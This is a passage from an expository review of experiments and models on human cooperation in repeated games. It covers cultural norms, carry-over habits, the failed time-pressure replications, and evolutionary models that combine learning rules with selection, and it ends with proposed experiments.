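These results are evidence against a fixed inherited level of giving, but they are compatible with an inherited readiness to adopt local norms, as proposed in theories of cultural group selection. They don't show that competition between groups created those norms. Qirko notes that norms can change quickly, which is a difficulty for a theory that depends on stable differences between groups.

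Qirko's own explanation is that culture makes strangers less anonymous. People can use age, occupation, rank and their visible signs to judge what to expect from somebody they have never met, so cooperating with a stranger can be an informed choice. This explanation applies better to ordinary life than to a laboratory where players see only numbers on a screen, though even there a student usually knows that the others are students too.

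### Habits carried from one game to the next

In *Habits of Virtue* (2016), Alexander Peysakhovich and David Rand deliberately created habits. They first had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas under conditions that either supported cooperation or did not. Everyone then played one-shot games. Those from the cooperative conditions were more generous, more trusting, and more willing to punish selfishness. The effect was strongest among people who tended to rely on rules of thumb.

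The experimenters assigned the conditions at random, so earlier experience caused the difference. This makes it plausible that years of everyday experience also affect first-round choices, but it does not show how people would behave without that experience. Laboratory habits may also fade quickly, as the jump in contributions after Andreoni's surprise restart suggests.

Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak had earlier looked for such habits by making people decide quickly. In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), they reported that people contributed more to a public good when they had to choose within ten seconds than when they had to wait. They suggested that daily life teaches people to cooperate by intuition, and that reflection makes them adjust to the unusual incentives of the experiment.

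A large replication did not find the effect. In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues combined 21 new runs of one of the experiments. With all eligible participants included, time pressure lowered contributions by 0.4 percentage points, compared with an increase of 8.6 points in the original data. About two thirds of the people under time pressure had missed the deadline. When the analysis excluded everyone who broke the time limits, the fast group gave 10 points more, but people who decide quickly may already be more cooperative. Amanda Kvarven and colleagues later pooled 82 experiments on intuition and cooperation and found an overall effect only because of six that instructed people to rely on emotion.

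Even a reliable effect would not have shown that cooperation is innate, because people can also make learned choices quickly. The lack of a reliable effect removes one argument for cooperative habits but does not affect the evidence from the carry-over experiment.

### Telling inheritance, norms and habits apart

The three possible sources of first-round cooperation would respond differently to some observations:

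| Observation | Inherited disposition | Cultural norm | Personal habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same game in different societies | Similar starting levels | Levels differ between societies | Levels follow each person's experience |
| A person moves to another society | Little change | She adopts what people there approve of | She changes if cooperation pays differently there |
| The experimenter describes the game as a familiar institution | Little change | First choices follow that institution's rules | First choices follow her own past results with it |
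| Many games in which cooperation fails, then a new game | Starts near the old level | Changes if she thinks the norm has changed | Starts lower |

A single comparison between countries cannot separate norms from habits, because people who share norms usually share many experiences too. Studying migrants would be more informative, especially if researchers recorded both what the migrants' new neighbours approved of and how often cooperation had benefited the migrants themselves. Following the same people before and after they moved would help rule out the possibility that cooperative people are more likely to move.

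Twin studies estimate how much genes contribute to differences between people, which is a different question from whether evolution explains first-round cooperation. In 2008, David Cesarini and colleagues estimated that genetic differences accounted for roughly 10 to 20 percent of the variation in behavior in a trust game among Swedish and American twins. A disposition that everybody inherited equally would contribute nothing to these figures, however much it raised cooperation in the first round.

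## Why model learning and selection together?

People may inherit ways of learning as well as a fixed tendency to cooperate. For example, they may inherit how much they must earn to be satisfied, how strongly they react to disappointment, and whether they care what a partner earns. Experience would then change a person's behaviour within minutes, while selection would, over many generations, change how people learn, so a single explanation can include both processes.

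*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) describes learning and selection as similar feedback loops, with learning operating in one person and selection in a population. A joint model puts the learning loop inside the selection loop. The modeller has players use fixed learning rules, calculates each rule's average payoff, and lets the rules with higher payoffs spread.

This procedure assumes a separation of timescales, meaning that learning finishes before the population changes noticeably. The assumption simplifies the mathematics, but results can depend on it. For example, the conclusions of *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) hold only if repeated games finish much faster than strategies evolve.

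### Selection on fixed strategies

In most evolutionary models, selection acts on strategies rather than learning rules. The agents in Delton and colleagues' simulations either played tit-for-tat or always defected, and they could not change strategy with experience.

Even in these models, it matters how much players remember when they copy each other. In earlier work, simulated players usually remember only the last round when they choose a move, but compare average payoffs over all rounds and partners when they decide whom to copy. *Evolution of reciprocity with limited payoff memory* (Glynatsi, McAvoy and Hilbe, 2024) points out this inconsistency and therefore simulates players who compare only their payoffs from the last round.

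Suppose everyone returns cooperation and forgives a defection with probability *q*. Cooperating costs *c* and gives the partner *b*, and games are very long. Cooperators earn *b* − *c* per round. A lone defector earns *b* when her partner forgives her and nothing otherwise, so she averages *qb*. Players who compare averages will not copy her if *q* is below 1 − *c*/*b*. Players who compare only the last round see her earn more whenever her partner has just forgiven her. If they always favour the higher earner, however small the difference, cooperation is stable only if *q* is below one half.

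| *b*/*c* | Highest stable *q*, all payoffs | Highest stable *q*, last payoff | Cooperation, all payoffs | Cooperation, last payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 52% | 37% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 98% | 51% |

Remembering only one payoff therefore makes evolved reciprocity less forgiving and cooperation less common, but this effect nearly disappeared when players remembered two or three.

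### Why two selfish learners end up defecting

In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2022), McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues let selection act on learning rules. In their simulations, a strategy specifies the probability of cooperating in the first round and, in later rounds, after each possible outcome of the previous round. After each repeated game, a player considers a slightly different strategy. A selfish learner adopts it if it would earn her more against her partner's current strategy.

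When *b* was 2 and *c* was 1, only about 6 percent of selfish pairs ended in mutual cooperation. Most ended in mutual defection, although each player would have earned more if both had cooperated.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives a formula that helps explain this. Suppose a player's partner cooperates with probability *p* after she cooperates and *q* after she defects. Each extra act of cooperation costs her *c* and earns her *b*(*p* − *q*) on average, so she gains only if *p* − *q* is greater than *c*/*b*, which is one half here. If *p* and *q* are drawn uniformly and independently between 0 and 1, the chance of this is one in eight. A selfish learner therefore usually does better by defecting, and learns to cooperate less whatever her partner does. Her behaviour then depends less on his, so he has less reason to cooperate too.

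### How one learner can change a selfish partner's incentives

McAvoy and colleagues compared selfish learning with a rule they call fairness-mediated team learning. A player using this rule sometimes adopts a new strategy if it raises the pair's total payoff, and at other times if it narrows the gap between their payoffs. She considers the total with probability exp(−*d*²/2σ²), where *d* is the gap and σ is her tolerance of inequality. With the σ of 0.1 used for this game, she considers the total 100 percent of the time when payoffs are equal, 61 percent when the gap is 0.1, and 14 percent when it is 0.2.

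Suppose she and a selfish partner both start by always defecting:

1. Their payoffs are equal, so she considers the total. She adopts a strategy that sometimes cooperates, because each act of cooperation adds *b* − *c* to the total.
2. Her partner keeps defecting and gets ahead. She now mostly looks for changes that narrow the gap, such as cooperating less after he defects.
3. Her cooperation comes to depend on his. Once it depends on it strongly enough, he earns more by cooperating, and his selfish learning leads him to do so.

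Simulated pairs almost always escaped from mutual defection when one learner considered both the total payoff and fairness, whereas two selfish learners never did. Both parts of the rule were necessary, because a player who considered only the total payoff ended up cooperating with a defector, and one who considered only fairness got equal but low payoffs.

### When selfish learning is unstable

To see which rule would spread, McAvoy and colleagues put the average payoffs of each pair of rules into the replicator equation. The result depended on the learning horizon, the number of chances players had to revise their strategies before selection acted on their payoffs. With fewer than about 20 chances, selfish learning always spread, because fairness-mediated learners have to give up some payoff at first. With slightly more, whichever rule was already common enough took over. With more than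 about 60, fairness-mediated learning spread even if only one player in a thousand used it at first.

In these simulations, a selfish learner never earned less than a fairness-mediated partner, yet selfish learning could die out because selection depends on how a player's earnings compare with the whole population's, not just her partner's. In a population of selfish learners, a selfish learner earns about 0.06 per round, since about 6 percent of pairs earn 1 and nearly all the rest earn close to 0. A fairness-mediated learner in the same population earns nearly 1 because she gets her partners to cooperate. Her partners gain at least as much as she does, but each of them rarely meets her.

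Selfish learning survived in games where two selfish learners earned the highest possible total, even if they shared it unfairly. The replicator equation depends only on average payoffs, so a fairer rule had no advantage under selection.

We can infer only a limited amount about laboratory behaviour from this result, because the simulated games last about 1,000 rounds on average. Players who had to play out every game would need about 60,000 rounds to make 60 revisions. A rule could spread over generations because of its long-run benefits but still do badly in a twenty-round session.

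McAvoy and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma without knowing that their opponent was a computer program. Some faced a generous program and others an extortionate one, which ensured that it gained more from their cooperation than they did. Against either program, people could have earned the most by cooperating in every round. They cooperated 31 percent of the time over the first three rounds. Over the last three, they cooperated 85 percent of the time against the generous program but only 33 percent against the extortionate one.

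This is good evidence that people don't simply learn whatever earns them most against a fixed opponent. It is weaker evidence for fairness, because a selfish person who believes her partner is human might hold out, hoping he will offer better terms. The difference disappeared when people knew they were playing a computer, which fits both explanations.

### How learning can help selection along

Tanabe and Masuda asked whether learning itself would evolve. Each of their 500 simulated players inherited a starting aspiration level and the speed at which that level adjusted to experience, but not the habits earlier players had learned. In each generation, everyone played 200 rounds with everyone else, for payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0. One player then copied another's inherited values, usually those of the higher earner.

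Without learning, the population gets stuck in mutual defection. Players with aspirations below 2 are satisfied with it and earn 2 per round. A mutant with a slightly higher aspiration plays win-stay, lose-shift, so among defectors she cooperates every other round and earns only 1 on average.

Two learners can escape together after one cooperates by mistake, because their aspirations rise until mutual defection disappoints them. Selection therefore favoured learning first. On average it took about 26,000 generations for the mean speed of adjustment to rise from 0 to 0.1. Players who started with higher aspirations then had an advantage, because they needed fewer rounds to reach cooperation. After about 376,000 generations, the mean starting aspiration passed 2, and most pairs cooperated almost from the beginning. (These numbers are less extreme than they look, since only one of the 500 players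 changed in each generation.)

In the Baldwin effect, learning helps a population evolve towards behaviour that later becomes innate. In the usual version, the capacity to learn then declines because its benefits no longer outweigh its drawbacks. Tanabe and Masuda saw this decline when they reduced players' payoffs for learning. Without a reduction, the speed of learning drifted up and down. When the reduction was very large, learning sometimes spread too little for cooperation to evolve.

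More learning doesn't always speed up evolution. When players made mistakes in 5 percent of rounds instead of 2 percent, the mean starting aspiration took nearly twice as long to pass 2, although times varied greatly between the five runs. Tanabe and Masuda suggest that frequent mistakes helped all learners reach cooperation quickly, so a higher starting aspiration gave less of an advantage. Cooperation also depended on long games and on players making some mistakes, but not too many. A single learner among non-learners gained nothing, because she had nobody to learn to cooperate with.

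### Can selection favour noisy learning?

Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, studied the evolution of payoff sensitivity. Their players learn by introspection dynamics. At each step, one player compares her payoff with what another action would have earned against her partner's current action. Her chance of switching follows the Fermi formula, with this alternative payoff replacing another player's payoff and β as her payoff sensitivity. She needs to know the payoff rule and her partner's action, but not anyone else's earnings. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and β = 1, a cooperator facing a defector would gain 1 by defecting, so she switches 73 percent of the time.

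In most prisoner's dilemmas, selection increased β, the players' sensitivity to payoffs, without limit. More sensitive players defect more reliably and earn more than their partners, but everyone earns less as β rises. With the usual payoffs, two players who ignore payoffs earn 2.25 each on average, while two with β = 1 earn 1.67.

The results were different in the snowdrift game, where each player would rather defect if the other cooperates, but would rather cooperate than have both defect. In one example, mutual cooperation pays 1, mutual defection 0, a lone cooperator 0.1 and a lone defector 1.5. The payoffs to a player with each sensitivity are:

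| Her β | Partner's β is 2 | Partner's β is 16 |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| **16** | 0.63 | 0.73 |

A player does slightly better if her sensitivity differs from her partner's. When a less sensitive player is the lone cooperator and reconsiders, she defects 45 percent of the time, although this lowers her payoff by 0.1. Her more sensitive partner then usually cooperates, which makes the less sensitive player the lone defector, the better position. She is less likely to switch back, because that would lower her payoff by 0.5. In this game, β stopped rising at about 5.6. In some stag hunts, where both players do best if both cooperate but a lone cooperator would have done better by defecting, the population split into very sensitive players and players who chose almost at random.

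Couto and colleagues also found games in which sensitivity stopped rising under four other learning rules, so noisy choices aren't necessarily a sign of limited intelligence or attention. But the theory doesn't easily explain the high exploration in the German network experiment, where people played a prisoner's dilemma. People may have evolved one general level of noise for many kinds of game, but Couto and colleagues let sensitivity evolve in only one game at a time.

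Selection could also act on which actions people consider. In *Evolutionary hypergame dynamics* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), players use introspection to choose among cooperating, defecting and staying out of the game, but some players have only one or two of these options. Sets of options spread or disappear more slowly than players change their actions, depending on how much the players who have them earn. If players are sensitive enough to payoffs and cooperation is valuable enough, players who can cooperate or stay out, but not defect, do best in a tournament.

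### Differences in learning speed

Wolfe and Plotkin's model shows why the evolution of learning speeds could matter, although it contains no selection because players keep the same learning speed for life. They simulated 2,500 selfish learners who all played each other and adjusted *p* and *q* in whichever direction raised their payoffs fastest. The benefit of cooperation was twice its cost. When everyone learned at a speed of 0.2, the population ended in unconditional defection. When speeds ranged from 0.01 to 0.39 with the same average, nearly everyone ended up returning cooperation and forgiving about half of defections.

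At first, all the players become less willing to cooperate. Fast learners soon defect whatever their partners do. Some slow learners still have a high *p* at that point. Among defectors, these slow learners lose money mainly by forgiving, so they lower *q* and hardly change *p*. They end up playing nearly tit-for-tat. If there are enough of them, other players learn that they earn more by cooperating with them, and cooperation recovers.

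Cooperation became more common when its benefits were larger or learning speeds varied more. It was much less predictable in groups of ten than in groups of a thousand. Random noise also produced cooperation in a large population whose members all learned at the same speed, so differences in speed are not the only possible cause. The main simulation ran for 25,000 learning steps, and Wolfe and Plotkin did not examine whether selection would preserve differences in learning speed.

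### The case against joint models

A joint model has more adjustable parts than a model of learning or selection alone. McAvoy and colleagues had to choose the starting strategies, the size of each change, the tolerance of inequality and the learning horizon. They generally set the tolerance separately for each game, choosing the value that gave a fairness-mediated learner the highest payoff against a selfish one. Using the same value for every game gave similar results, but they compared only a few of the many possible learning rules.

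There are also few tests against human data. In *Interdependence between individual and social learning shapes cooperation with asymmetric exploration*, Hou, She and colleagues (2025) combined copying with trial and error, but did not include selection on learning rules. Their model reproduces the different directions of exploration in the German and online network experiments. But they compared only general features, and they argue that describing how cooperation evolves requires more parameters. They also treat the benefit-to-cost ratio in the German game as greater than the number of neighbours, which is incorrect.

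Simpler models sometimes predict well enough. Glynatsi and colleagues conclude that models using average payoffs are a useful approximation, because models in which players remember a few rounds give similar results. In the threshold public goods games, the replicator equation predicted the most common outcome in every treatment when it started from people's actual first choices. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) report in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* that imitation can account for about 62 percent of strategic choices. This is weak evidence that people copy, because many choices match a successful player's by chance, as in the German experiment.

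The evolutionary part of a joint model is useful only if it explains why people learn as they do or predicts something about their learning that nobody has measured yet. If researchers already know how people learn, they don't need to know how that way of learning evolved to predict behavior in the next session.

### Predictions an experiment could check

A variant of the extortion experiment could separate fairness from bargaining. The experimenter would tell participants that a fixed program makes the choices but a real person receives its earnings. Participants could not win better terms by refusing to cooperate, so selfish learners should come to cooperate with both programs. People who learn partly from fairness should still cooperate less with the extortionate one.

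Limited payoff memory is also easy to test by having participants choose whom to copy after seeing either one recent payoff or an average over many rounds. Glynatsi and colleagues' model predicts less forgiveness when people see only one payoff, and most of the difference should disappear when they see two or three.

Researchers could test Wolfe and Plotkin's model by first measuring how quickly people learn in a solo task, then forming groups with similar or mixed learning speeds. Mixed groups should eventually cooperate more. A session would probably be too short to show cooperation recovering, but it could show whether slow learners keep returning cooperation after fast learners have stopped.

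*The Cooperation Ceiling* (Foster, Knight and Krapohl, 2026) models groups whose members contribute different amounts. It predicts that cooperation cannot rise above a certain limit if players copy those who earn more, but can if they compare their own payoffs with what they could have earned. An experimenter could test this by showing members of some groups what the others earned, and members of other groups what they themselves could have earned. If people use the information as the model assumes, only the second set of groups should be able to exceed the limit.

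Experimenters cannot watch human learning rules evolve over generations, but they could let participants choose learning programs to play for them. After each series of games, participants would see what each program had earned and could switch. McAvoy and colleagues' results imply that selfish programs should spread if the programs have only a few chances to revise their strategies. With 60 or more chances, participants should switch to fairness-mediated programs, even if they care only about their own earnings.
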